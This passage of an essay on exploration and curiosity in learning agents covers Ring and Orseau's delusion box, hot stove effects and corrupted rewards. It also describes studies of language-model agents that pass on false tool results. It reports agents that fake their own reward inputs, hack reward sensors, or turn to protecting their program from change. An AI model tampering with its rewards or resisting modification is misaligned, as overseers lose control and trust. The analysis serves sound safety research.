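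These experiments confirm that the three measures lead to different behaviour, as the theory predicts. They are weak evidence about how a knowledge-seeker would perform in a real town, because the maze was tiny, the designers gave the agents suitable hypotheses to choose from, and the agents planned only six steps ahead, while the proofs assume unlimited foresight.

### The delusion box

The argument so far is that pursuing only knowledge makes an agent explore thoroughly. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* gives a different reason, that an agent can cheat at most other goals by changing its own inputs. They imagine a delusion box between the agent and the rest of the world. Every observation passes through the box, and at each step the agent can program it to replace the observation with anything the agent likes. At first the box changes nothing. The agent doesn't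 initially know that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to consider this likely.

They compare four agents that are identical except for what they maximize and how they weigh the future.

| Agent | What it maximizes | What it would make the box show |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Reward over a fixed number of future steps | The highest possible reward |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal soon, as judged by its observations | The shortest series of observations that counts as success |
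| Prediction-seeking | The number of inputs it predicts correctly | Any series it can easily predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | How much it has ruled out by a distant future step | Nothing, most of the time |

The reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of its input, so it can set the reward to the maximum of 1 at every step. Let *P* be the probability it gives to the existence of a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects from honest work if there is one. Using the box is worth more than *P* on average. Honest work is worth less than *P*r̄ + (1 − *P*), even if it would earn the maximum in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

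$$P > P\bar r + (1 - P), \qquad \text{which means} \qquad P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

If honest work pays 0.5 on average, the agent switches by the time it is 67 per cent sure that a box exists. If honest work pays 0.9, the agent may not switch until it is 91 per cent sure. These figures are upper limits, because the calculation favours honest work. If honest work paid 0.5 whether or not there was a box, the agent would switch at 50 per cent.

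Aslanides built a small version of this situation, with a tile that changed all the agent's later inputs to the most rewarding ones possible. The reward-seeking agent searched for the dispenser until the tile came within six steps, which was as far ahead as it could plan. It then went straight to the tile and did nothing useful afterwards, since every action now seemed equally good.

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent is even easier to tempt, because the value it places on success halves with every step of delay. Suppose the robot's goal is to see a customer's signature, which takes 12 steps by honest delivery but only 2 with the box, if one exists. The robot will use the box if it assigns a probability of more than 2<sup>2−12</sup>, or about one in a thousand, to the box existing. This argument applies only if the box saves time.

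The prediction-seeking agent has a different motive, which is to avoid wrong predictions. Each error rules out at least half, by weight, of the environments it still considered possible, so learning an environment takes roughly as many errors as the number of times that environment's starting weight must be doubled to reach one. A complicated town with a weight of 2<sup>−1000</sup> might take about 1,000 errors. If all the environments that contain a box have a combined weight of 2<sup>−20</sup>, the agent needs only about 20 errors to conclude that it has a box. It can then program the box to show a blank screen and make no further errors.

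The knowledge-seeking agent gains little this way. Suppose it considers 1,024 towns equally likely, and 256 of them have a box. If it makes the box show a blank screen, it would see the same thing in all 256, so the result can't rule any of them out. However long it uses the box, it can at most narrow the 1,024 towns to those 256, a gain of 2 bits. By observing the real town, it can identify the right one and gain all 10 bits. Orseau told Muehlhauser that "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment", because the agent already knows whatever it puts there. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal with this property.

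### Can knowledge be faked?

Ring and Orseau argue for their results rather than formally proving them. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent is less direct than the others. It concerns an agent that already knows the true environment and uses that knowledge to predict its inputs, although its score still depends on what a learner would have ruled out. They expect a learning agent to behave similarly but don't prove it.

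They also claim only that this agent will not use the box "consistently". The agent may try the box to find out how the box works. Its score depends on what it will know a fixed number of steps from now, and that point moves forward with each step. If the robot looks 1,000 steps ahead and needs only 100 to learn everything about a small town, a step spent in the box doesn't lower its score. It could put off learning again at the next step for the same reason. In a world with endless things to learn, every wasted step would lower its score.

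Another difficulty is that the agent in this argument seeks entropy. Orseau said one could regard its addiction to noise as self-delusion, so a television showing static might trap it even though the delusion box doesn't. The information-seeking agent that he and his colleagues developed later avoids this addiction. The reasoning about the box seems to apply to that agent too, since it cannot learn about the world from a message it wrote itself.

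Real agents raise a further problem, because they can't foresee all the effects of their own actions. A robot might program its box to display the results of a long calculation that it couldn't do on its own. An ideal agent would already know the results, but they would be new to a real robot. A reward for surprise would therefore reward the robot for every result, even though it would learn nothing about its town.

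The delusion box also does not alter the agent's own calculations. In many of the curious agents described earlier, a separate component computes a reward for learning and passes it to an ordinary reward-seeking algorithm. If such an agent could overwrite that reward, it would have the same motive as any other reward-seeker to set it to the maximum. Ring and Orseau's agent is protected because it judges its plans by the knowledge they would bring, and it can foresee that a false input would bring none.

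The argument covers only inputs the agent writes itself. The robot knows what its own box will show, but not what a rival courier firm will report, so it can still mistake someone else's lie for knowledge.

### Agents that can be damaged

An immortal agent loses nothing by staying in a delusion box forever. Ring and Orseau therefore also consider agents whose program the environment can read and change. For comparison, they add a survival agent, which scores a point for every step at which its program still matches the original. This agent has some reason to explore, because it needs to know about dangers.

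An agent whose only goal is knowledge will still stop exploring in some environments. Suppose pressing a button deletes the agent for one step and then restores it. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it never presses the button again. It will therefore never find out if the button later becomes harmless or even starts to protect it. Deletion works like a negative reward, and the agent remains ignorant for the same reason as a robot that avoids a bridge after one bad trip.

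A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box can turn into a survival agent. The box supplies the maximum reward at every step as long as the agent's program is intact to operate it, so the agent's only remaining task is to protect its program. Ring and Orseau argue this for a special case in which the only possible change to the program turns the agent into a simpleton that always does the same thing and receives no reward. In this case, the agent can falsify its reward and still see the real world, so it can watch for threats.

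The prediction-seeking agent also has to protect its program, but it must replace everything it sees to make its inputs predictable. If it looks outside, it makes prediction errors, but otherwise it can't see threats that may destroy it. The goal-seeking agent might first find a safe place and then use the box, or it might simply pursue its real goal, depending on the goal and on how dangerous the world is.

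Ring and Orseau argue that the knowledge-seeking agent does not become a survival agent. It has to stay intact to keep learning, which makes it more cautious, but it learns nothing from staying intact. They make this argument using a simpler agent that scores a point whenever an input differs from its prediction. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.

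That conclusion goes further than the argument, which shows at most that the knowledge-seeking agent does what its designers built it to do. In the maze, an agent of this kind walked away from a working dispenser to study more tiles. A firm that wants its parcels delivered would have to find some other way to use the agent's knowledge and accept whatever the agent did to obtain it.

### Utility computed on the model

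Three of Ring and Orseau's four agents cheat, but all three judge their success directly from their inputs. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard argues that a designer can keep an agent from deluding itself without giving up ordinary goals. He proposes that the agent infer a model of its environment and compute its utility from the state of that model. The agent learns the model from its actions as well as its observations, so its utility has to depend on both.

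Suppose the robot's utility depends on whether the parcel is at the customer's house according to its model. If the robot programs the box to show a signature, it knows that it did so, and its model represents the signature as fake and the parcel as still in the van. Its utility therefore doesn't increase until it delivers the parcel.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard explains the idea with his own dogs. He wants them to be well, and he judges how they are using a mental model inferred from what he observes, so he has a reason to avoid any delusion that would make this model inaccurate. Films don't mislead him, because what he sees in them updates his model of a make-believe world. He accepts that an agent like this may experiment with a delusion box to learn how it works.

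An ordinary goal also gives Hibbard's agent a reason to keep its inputs accurate, as we would expect from the view in the previous section. This weakens the case for making knowledge the only goal. Unlike a knowledge-seeking agent, Hibbard's agent seeks accuracy only where its goal requires it.

The proposal depends on the model being accurate. If the robot has never learned that anything can alter its camera's images, it will take a false signature as proof of delivery and drive home with the parcel still in the van. The designer also has to specify which part of the learned model represents the parcel before knowing what form the model will take. Hibbard accepts that this requires some assumptions about the environment. The robot also has to evaluate plans with its current model. If it used the model it would have afterwards, it could raise its score by planning to forget that it had programmed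 the box.

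## Whether exploring for reward alone leaves a wrong model in place

An agent like Hibbard's seeks accuracy only where its goal requires it, and it has to use its current model to decide where that is. If the model is wrong about a road, the agent may conclude that the road isn't worth checking again. Supporters of a curiosity drive think this happens often enough to justify the drive, while those who rely on ordinary goals think a competent planner will correct the mistakes that matter.

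### The hot stove effect

If the delivery robot overrates the bridge, it will keep driving over it, and late deliveries will lower its estimate until it is about right. If the robot underrates the bridge, it will take the ring road instead, and its estimate of the bridge will stay too low.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has once sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. They were writing about people and organizations, which often seem to dislike risk and change. They argue that this behavior can arise without any such dislike. Anyone who repeats what has worked will drop some good options after an unlucky start, and this affects risky or novel options most.

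The effect can occur even if the learner never avoids an option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives the example of a learner who observes two payoffs from a source with a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the two payoffs average more than zero, the learner takes ten more, and otherwise only one more. On average, a first average of +1 then shrinks to 1/6, because the ten new payoffs outweigh it, but a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. Across many learners, the mean final average is −0.141, and 59 per cent of learners have a final average below zero, although each has averaged every payoff it saw. The bias is larger when payoffs vary more, and it disappears as the number of observations grows.

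Denrell says product reviews show the same pattern. Shoppers avoid products with bad reviews, so bad reviews last longer than good ones. A robot that relied on reviews of roads could therefore have the bias before it had driven anywhere.

### Two roads and one bad morning

A simple case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for a delivery that arrives on time and nothing for a late one. It knows that the ring road gets it there on time exactly half the time. The bridge really does so 60 per cent of the time, but the robot has never used it and starts out treating every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After *s* successes and *f* failures, its estimate for the bridge is

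$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2},$$

which starts at 1/2. The robot always takes the road with the higher estimate, and takes the bridge if they are equal.

As soon as failures outnumber successes, the estimate falls below 1/2 and the robot leaves the bridge. It never returns, because nothing it sees on the ring road changes either estimate.

Let *x* be the probability that this ever happens. The first trip fails with probability 0.4, and the robot leaves at once. With probability 0.6 the trip succeeds, and the robot leaves only if it later loses that lead of one and then falls one behind. Each of these two drops has the same probability as the original one, so

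$$x = 0.4 + 0.6x^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad x = \frac{0.4}{0.6} = \frac{2}{3} \quad \text{or} \quad x = 1.$$

Two robots in three abandon the better road for good, and three-fifths of those do so after a single trip. The rest keep using it because successes are more common than failures, so a robot can build a lead that it never loses. Each robot that abandons the better road loses an average of 0.1 points on every later delivery.

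The opposite mistake doesn't last. If the bridge were on time only 40 per cent of the time, the same reasoning would give *x* = 1, so the robot would always give it up eventually, after five trips on average.

The robots that leave have updated their beliefs correctly. Denrell proves that the final beliefs of Bayesian learners average out to their starting value, even if they take more observations when the early ones are good. When payoffs and starting beliefs are both normally distributed, however, most of the learners end up below that value. The example of the two roads shows a similar split. If bridges really varied as the robots initially assume, about 69 per cent of robots would leave the bridge with an average estimate of 0.36. The other 31 per cent would stay, and their average estimate would approach 0.81, so the overall average would still be 0.5.

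### Paying for information

A curiosity drive could send the robot back to the bridge. After one failure, its estimate for the bridge is 1/3, which is 1/6 below the ring road. One more crossing has an expected information gain of about 0.20 bits, so a bonus of more than about 0.85 points per bit makes the bridge the better choice. But if the next trips also fail, the same bonus soon becomes too small.

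| Failures in a row | Estimate for the bridge | Expected gain from one more trip (bits) | Bonus needed (points per bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.197 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.150 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.121 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.087 | 4.12 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.051 | 8.21 |

Each failure lowers the estimate, so the bonus must make up a larger difference. Each failure also makes the robot less uncertain, so the next trip teaches it less and earns a smaller bonus.

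With a bonus of 1 point per bit, the robot leaves when failures outnumber successes by two instead of one. Its chance of wrongly abandoning the good bridge falls from 2/3 to (2/3)<sup>2</sup>, or 44 per cent. With 2 points per bit, it leaves when failures lead by three, and the chance falls to 30 per cent. On a bridge where only 40 per cent of deliveries are on time, the robot takes ten trips on average to give up with the first bonus and fifteen with the second. These longer stays lose it only an extra half point and 1 point, respectively. On the good bridge, the first bonus alone saves about 22 points per thousand deliveries. This is a strong argument for some curiosity in a robot that would otherwise look only one delivery ahead.

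Some reward-driven rules never abandon a road permanently. Aslanides and colleagues use one inside their agents' planner, where the bonus for an action is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{n}}.$$

In the road example, *T* would be the total number of trips and *n* the number over the bridge. *T* keeps growing while the robot stays away, so the bonus grows too, but very slowly. If the designer multiplied the bonus by 0.1, the robot would return on trip 17 after one failure. If that crossing also failed, the robot wouldn't return until about trip 268,000. A larger multiplier would shorten the wait but would also send the robot down bad roads more often.

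### Looking further ahead

The robot in the example considers only the next delivery. A planner that also considers later deliveries will test the bridge more, but will still eventually stop testing it.

Suppose the bridge has failed on all seven of the robot's crossings, and a thousand deliveries will follow the next one. The robot now gives an eighth crossing a one in nine chance of success, so it expects to lose 0.39 points on that crossing. It also sees only one chance in 256 that the bridge is better than the ring road. It expects that knowing the bridge's true reliability would earn it only 0.22 points in total over the thousand deliveries, which is less than it expects to lose by crossing. The robot therefore stops using the bridge, if it hasn't already. But a bridge that is on time for 60 per cent of crossings fails on its first seven about once in 610 cases, so the planner can still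 make the greedy robot's mistake, though less often.

*A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) shows the same thing for a seller that doesn't know how demand depends on price and can choose from a finite set of prices. Even if the seller plans optimally, it may never learn everything about demand. Two shops with identical customers could therefore charge different prices forever, even though each made the best decision its own evidence allowed. Easley and Kiefer (1988) and Aghion and colleagues (1991) extended this to sellers with a wider range of choices.

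Aslanides and colleagues tested a reward-seeking agent, modelled on AIXI, in mazes. It began by treating all possibilities as equally likely, and on average it had effectively stopped exploring by about step 150. In a larger maze of 20 by 20 tiles, it explored widely but missed the best dispenser, in the upper centre, and settled for a poorer one lower down.

On average, the agent explored more and earned more reward when it also had to learn the maze's layout. When it already knew the layout, it stayed at the dispenser once it found it. Otherwise, it sometimes left a working dispenser to look for a better one.

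### Beliefs that the agent never tests

The unlucky robot saw the bridge fail, but an agent can also avoid an option without any such evidence. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct starting beliefs, which they call a dogmatic prior, that can stop AIXI from ever testing an option.

Rewards in their construction lie between 0 and 1. Choose any computable plan, however poor, and imagine a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the plan but pays nothing ever again once the agent departs from it. The prior gives this world a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and shares the remaining ε/(1 + ε) among the agent's usual hypotheses, where ε is a small number. Even if a departure earned the maximum reward in every normal world, its expected value would be at most

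$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\times 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\times 1 < \varepsilon.$$

The agent therefore follows the plan as long as it expects the plan to earn more than ε. Its observations during that time can't correct the belief, because the punishing world and the normal ones produce the same observations while the agent follows the plan.

Suppose the robot is 99 per cent sure that its first crossing of the bridge would end all its rewards. Crossing is worth at most 0.01 points per delivery, while the ring road is worth 0.5, so the robot never crosses. Deliveries by the ring road give it no evidence about the bridge, so it stays 99 per cent sure however many it makes.

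Leike and Hutter also describe a task in which the agent earns 1 point for each binary digit it predicts correctly. With a dogmatic prior tied to a plan that gets only every third digit right, AIXI averages 1/3 of a point per digit, less than random guessing would earn. An agent that cared only about the next reward would do better, because a threat of later punishment couldn't deter it. Foresight therefore keeps the agent from testing anything in this task, although it made the unlucky robot more willing to test the bridge.

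Leike and Hutter consider such priors unnatural, and a designer would be unlikely to choose one deliberately. But attempts to define a natural prior for AIXI haven't succeeded. The choice of prior matters much less for a program that only predicts, because changing the language in which it expresses its hypotheses adds only a limited number of errors. Such a program sees the next digit whatever it predicted, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. A robot would have a milder version of the problem if its programmers had given it a strong but false warning about the bridge.

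Extra exploration can overcome a dogmatic prior, and BayesExp's long-run guarantee holds whatever prior it starts with. The robot expects to gain about 0.08 bits of information by finding out whether the crossing really ends its rewards, so under BayesExp's rule it would cross once the threshold for exploring was low enough. But it would still be 99 per cent sure that it was about to lose all its future rewards, and if the warning about the bridge were true, it would lose them. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

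### When the world changes

Even an agent that was right to stop exploring can later be left with a wrong model. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, explains a result by Orseau called the good enough effect. One action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step, and another starts a long detour that gives no reward. After enough attempts, a Bayesian agent no longer expects the detour to be worthwhile and stops taking it. If the world then changes so that the detour leads to a reward of 1 at every step, the agent never finds out, and from then on it receives 1/2 less reward per step than it could.

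The result holds for every prior that covers all computable environments, so choosing a better prior wouldn't solve the problem. To be sure of catching such changes, the agent would have to repeat the detour indefinitely, each time for about as long as the period over which it counts future reward. Leike notes that in a world where the detour never improves, the agent loses reward on every attempt.

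An engineer can at least program the robot to expect that roads change. Suppose the robot assumes a 1 per cent chance each day that the council has altered the bridge, after which every rate of success is again equally likely. After one failure, its estimate climbs from 1/3 back towards 1/2, but never quite reaches it. A robot that looks only one delivery ahead therefore stays on the ring road forever, even though its model allows for old evidence becoming less reliable. A small curiosity drive is now enough to bring it back to the bridge, because the gap in expected reward between the roads shrinks towards zero while the expected information gain from a crossing rises back to 0.28 bits. With a bonus of 0.1 points per bit, the robot returns after about six months.

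Richard Sutton's Dyna-Q+ uses a simpler method. It builds on Dyna-Q, a program that learns from each real step and, between steps, practises on a stored record of what its actions led to. In Dyna-Q+, the reward in practice includes a bonus for actions the agent hasn't tried for a long time:

$$r + \kappa\sqrt{\tau},$$

where *r* is the reward on record, τ is the time since the agent last tried the action, and κ is a small number that the designer chooses. Because the bonus enters during practice, the agent can plan a long route to a distant place it hasn't visited for a while.

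Suppose κ is 0.01 and τ counts deliveries. After one failure on the bridge, the robot takes the ring road 278 times before the bonus closes the gap of 1/6. If the bridge fails again, the gap grows to 1/4 and the next wait is 625 deliveries. The wait can never be much longer than 2,500 deliveries, because the estimate can't fall below zero. This bonus keeps growing for as long as the robot stays away, unlike a bonus for information, which shrinks as failures accumulate.

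Sutton and Andrew Barto describe two tests in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. In the first, a barrier closed the short path through a maze after 1,000 steps, and a longer path opened at the other end. Dyna-Q and Dyna-Q+ both eventually found the new path, but Dyna-Q+ found it sooner. Because the old path was blocked, even Dyna-Q received evidence that its model was wrong.

In the second test, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps and the old path stayed open. Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut, but Dyna-Q never did. Dyna-Q's usual path still worked, so nothing it experienced showed that its model was out of date, and practising on that model strengthened its preference for the old path. Occasional random actions didn't help, because reaching the shortcut took many unusual steps in a row.

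Constant checking wastes steps when nothing changes. While the second maze stayed the same, Dyna-Q+ kept retrying actions, and its lead over Dyna-Q narrowed slightly. The bonus also grows at the same rate for every action, so it encourages the agent to recheck a stone wall as much as a bridge that often closes for repairs.

### When it is right to stop

A robot with a wrong model can still make the right choice. If the bridge is on time 45 per cent of the time and the robot believes the figure is 33, it loses nothing, because the ring road is better either way. Denrell himself says it isn't sensible to keep sampling an option as before once early trials show it to be much worse than the others.

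Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning and less reliable memory counter the hot stove effect by making learners more willing to try risky and new things. But these remedies also make learners more likely to persist with options that are poor in the long run. If bridges vary as the robot initially assumes, its simple rule eventually leads it to stop using every bridge that is worse than the ring road and 39 per cent of those that are better, so about 72 per cent of its decisions to leave are correct.

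Thompson sampling, another name for the posterior sampling described earlier, shows that a long-run guarantee may mean little in practice. In theory it eventually does as well as possible, which the AIXI-style agent doesn't always do. In the mazes of Aslanides and colleagues, however, it usually earned less than the AIXI-style agent. It searched slowly because it picked one possible location for the dispenser, went there and waited. If the location was more than six steps away, beyond its planning range, it did nothing useful. The gap narrowed when the experimenters gave both agents the same computing time per move.

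A more serious objection to demanding that an agent always find the best option eventually is that some worlds contain traps. Leike points out that an agent held to this demand in every world has to explore all the traps, in case one contains hidden treasure. Once the agent is caught, every action is equally bad, so it technically satisfies the demand.

Whether the robot should stop after one failure therefore depends on how long it will be working. Suppose it could cross the bridge five more times and then choose one road for good. If its starting beliefs are right, the test has a one in seven chance of making the bridge look better, and it adds an average of 1/42 of a point to every later delivery. The five crossings together lose an average of 5/6 of a point, so the test is worthwhile only if more than 35 deliveries follow it. A robot with 15 deliveries left after the test should skip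 it, but one with a thousand left would lose about 23 points on average by skipping it.

That calculation relies on the robot's own beliefs, which may be wrong. A firm with many robots could instead test directly whether they lose points by stopping when they do. Whenever a robot abandoned a road, the firm would toss a coin to decide whether to send it back for five more trips or leave it alone. After that, all the robots would choose freely. The firm would then compare the two groups' total points over the rest of their working lives, including any points lost on the five trips. Stopping was a mistake if the robots sent back earned more, and reasonable if they earned less. Comparing each robot's model with the truth wouldn't settle this, because it would also count errors that never affect a decision.

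The firm should also record how often the extra trips succeed. After one failure, the robot's beliefs imply a success rate of one in three. If 55 per cent of trips over bridges the robots have abandoned arrive on time, the robots are starting from bad assumptions or using old evidence, and more careful planning with the same beliefs may never reveal the problem. The firm can't safely run this test on a road that a robot believes will destroy it, because the belief may be true. The firm would have to put a camera by the road or send a robot it is willing to lose.

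## Whether curiosity protects an agent from deception

A camera beside the bridge would also expose a rival firm that falsely reported that the bridge was closed. This is the basis of the argument that curiosity protects an agent from deception. An agent that only receives inputs has no reason to doubt its sources if they all agree. If the agent tests its inputs, a liar has to fake the result of every test the agent might run. To keep the robot off the bridge, the rival would have to falsify the camera's picture, the keeper's answer on the telephone and the travel times of other vans, without knowing which the robot will check next. A curious agent also chooses the test where an honest source and a liar would differ most.

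### When a test can expose a lie

Suppose the robot gives the bridge even odds of being open, and a new source reports that it is closed. The robot thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that this source always tells the truth and a 20 per cent chance that it always lies. Its belief that the bridge is closed becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8.$$

If the source repeats the report a hundred times, the agent's belief stays at 0.8, because an honest source and a lying one would both repeat it.

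Now suppose the robot can look through a camera that is right nine times in ten and independent of the source. If the camera shows a closed bridge, the robot's belief that the bridge is closed rises to 0.97. If it shows an open one, that belief falls to 0.31. The expected information gain is about 0.36 bits, while asking the source again would gain nothing. Looking also changes the robot's estimate of the source's honesty. After seeing an open bridge, the robot puts the chance that the source is a liar at 69 per cent, which affects how it treats the next report.

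This works only if the outcome of some available action depends on whether the source is honest. Suppose a lying source has an even chance of also controlling the camera and making it show a closed bridge. The expected gain from looking then falls from 0.36 bits to 0.08. A picture of a closed bridge should raise the robot's belief only to 0.87, but a robot that still assumed the camera was independent would raise it to 0.97. A second source that secretly depends on the first can therefore make an agent more confident in a lie.

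The agent must also think that lying is possible. The table shows what happens with the independent camera when the robot starts with different levels of suspicion.

| Chance that the source lies | Expected gain from one look (bits) | Belief in closure after one picture of an open bridge | After three such pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
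| 0% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the robot assigns a 1 per cent probability to the bridge being open, three looks would expose the lie, but it expects to learn so little from the first that a modest curiosity drive may never prompt it to look. If it assigns zero probability, it expects to learn nothing and has to explain every picture of an open bridge as a camera error. Because a reward for information gain is calculated from the robot's own model, it gives the robot little or no incentive to check possibilities that the model wrongly treats as very unlikely or impossible.

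A drive to test reports is most useful against lies that keep the robot away from the evidence, such as a false report that a bridge is closed. If the robot is falsely told that a bridge is open, it will find out by driving there, even if it isn't curious.

### Corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies what an agent can learn when its reward may be false. The agent observes a reward in every state (every situation it can be in), but in corrupt states the observed reward can differ from the true one. The cause may be a lie, a software bug or a faulty sensor. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

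Everitt and colleagues first show that if corruption can take any form, exploration cannot reveal the true rewards. For any world with rewards between 0 and 1, there is a second world in which each true reward *r* is replaced by 1 − *r* and the corruption is changed so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent cannot tell which world it is in, but a plan that truly earns 70 points over 100 steps in one earns 30 in the other. The paper measures regret, which is how much less true reward an agent earns than one that knew the world from the start. It proves that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the highest worst-case regret any agent could have.

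Everitt and colleagues then make the problem easier by assuming that only a limited number of states are corrupt, there are no traps, the agent can stay in any state, and many states have high true rewards. One agent maximizes the reward it observes, and another uses observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. Both explore thoroughly at first, but in a class of worlds that they construct, both agents can end up losing 1 − 1/*n* per step, where *n* is the number of states that might be corrupt. If *n* is ten, the loss is 0.9 out of a possible 1.

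The second agent fails because it can observe a state's reward only from within that state. If the shower falsifies the robot's reward, no observation in the kitchen contradicts it. In a third setting, the agent can also learn about a state from elsewhere, for example by asking a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is worth anything. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can then learn every true reward if at least one of two conditions holds for each state:

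- the agent can observe the state's reward from a place known to be safe, or
- it can observe the reward from more than 2*q* places, of which at most *q* are corrupt.

In the second case the agent takes a majority vote. With one corrupt place it needs three, and with two it needs five.

The agent in this proof explores by random walk, so it does not need to be curious. Access to enough honest observations protects it, and curiosity could only help it reach them sooner. That could still matter a great deal, because for ten states, four actions and an average journey of up to five steps between any two states, the proof's upper limit on the expected learning time is about 21 billion steps.

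The vote also works only if there is a limit on how many sources the deceiver controls. If a rival sends road reports using a hundred different names, the robot has to count them as one source, but it may not know that they all come from the same rival. An agent can also limit the damage without finding the lie. Everitt and colleagues analyse an agent that picks at random among the states with high observed rewards instead of always going to the highest. If at most one state in a thousand is corrupt and high rewards are common, its long-run loss is at most about 6 per cent of the maximum reward.

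### Moving to get another view

Some robots can test a visual deception by moving. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern designed to make an image-recognition program misidentify what it sees. In *Embodied Active Defense*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a system to respond to such patches by turning its camera. One network combines the current picture with earlier ones, and another chooses the next view. Wu and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a large enough network, the system would learn to choose the view expected to reduce uncertainty most at the next step.

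The system was tested on simulated faces wearing patches meant to make it mistake one person for another. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. Only one of the two patches was designed to work from a range of angles.

| System | Patch not designed for new viewpoints | Patch designed for a range of angles |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99 | 98 |
| Random movement, ordinary recognition program | 8 | 77 |
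| Random movement, network that combines views | 22 | 31 |
| Chosen movement, network that combines views | 7 | 11 |
| The same, also trained with random patches | 5 | 7 |

Almost any movement defeats the first patch. Against the second, combining views helps most, cutting the attack success rate from 77 to 31 per cent. Choosing the views then prevents about two-thirds of the remaining successful attacks. So acting to gain information protects the system, but mostly when the attacker has prepared for random movement, and only if the network can use that information.

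Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* that choosing the most informative next view often sends the camera back to views it has already seen. They trained a successor to plan over several steps and tested it on everyday objects. Attacks designed without regard to the defence succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but one adapted to it succeeded 29 per cent. Against the best of the seven other defences in that comparison, the adapted attack succeeded 45 per cent of the time.

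These experiments are unusually favorable to exposing a lie. A patch covers only part of the object, so other views provide accurate evidence, and the system learns to expect patches by training with them. The designers also told the system during training which answers were correct. A delivery robot doesn't get the correct answer after each of the rival's reports, so it would have a harder time learning which checks expose a lie.

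### Language-model agents and false tool results

The argument for curiosity assumes that an agent with a way to check its inputs will use it. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They gave 14 language models tools that returned false results and measured how often the false content appeared in the final answer. For web searches, they rewrote the results to contain a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. The agents adopted the wrong answer from web searches 68 per cent of the time, false claims in document summaries 40 per cent of the time, and false results from running code about 36 per cent of the time.

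The agents adopted the false answer 56 per cent of the time even on questions they could answer correctly without searching. Trusting a search is reasonable when an agent doesn't know the answer, but all 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, and several still changed their answer to Albert II when the search results contained that name. Four more capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, adopted the false answers about half the time on a smaller set of questions.

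Many agents noticed that something was wrong. When code returned a false number, two models that show their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88 to 96 per cent of the cases where they still gave that number, and mentioned the correct value in 64 to 73 per cent. Across the search and code tests, agents warned the user in only about 4 per cent of answers containing false content. Curiosity alone wouldn't fix this, because an agent can have good evidence that an input is false and still fail to act on it.

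On average, six models adopted false numbers 40 per cent of the time when the numbers came from running code, but only 2 per cent of the time when the user supplied them. The models may give more weight to code output than to what users tell them, but the two conditions also differed in whether the model could use tools. For search results and document summaries, the models adopted false content about as often from the user as from the tool.

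In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave two Claude models 31 mathematical problems and falsified at most one tool result in each attempt. Without a verification step, accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 72 per cent for the smaller model and 82 per cent for the larger. When a prompt made the models reconsider every answer before finishing, both returned to 100 per cent. When the models could choose whether to use a verifier, accuracy was 79 to 85 per cent.

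The models rarely used the optional verifiers, calling one in 7 of 54 attempts and the other in 19 of 55, but they gave the right answer in 25 of those 26 cases. They often checked in other ways, such as by repeating a calculation. The low use of the verifiers suggests that a stronger tendency to check might help, though a simple rule requiring reconsideration was enough here. The problems were also easy enough to solve without the tool. Because only one result was false, a model could get the correct value just by repeating its call, as happened in 11 of the 55 attempts with compulsory reconsideration.

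Checking is less useful when the next result may be false too. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) studied agents that answer questions about tables of data, such as which store had the highest revenue. They altered the tools' output but not the tables. In tests with a GPT model on 118 tasks, this lowered the success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the software that ran the agent. When only the first result was false, running the agent again helped even without an instruction to verify. When later results could also be false, agents sometimes made a genuine check and still adopted the wrong answer.

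A verifier that reads the same misleading text as the agent can fail in the same way. Telling a second model not to trust the tool helps little if that model has only the tool's wording to go on. In *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), clearer wording in tool results led agents to make far fewer unsupported claims and led verifiers to reverse their verdicts on the same false answers.

Checks can also reject good information. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) describes a program that requests two independent versions of each search result and accepts the result only if the two share at least half their words. Otherwise it tells the agent that the search found nothing. When 30 per cent of results were corrupt, the program accepted 51 per cent of all results, none of them corrupt. This is close to the 49 per cent chance that both versions are clean, so the program seems to have discarded many correct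 results.

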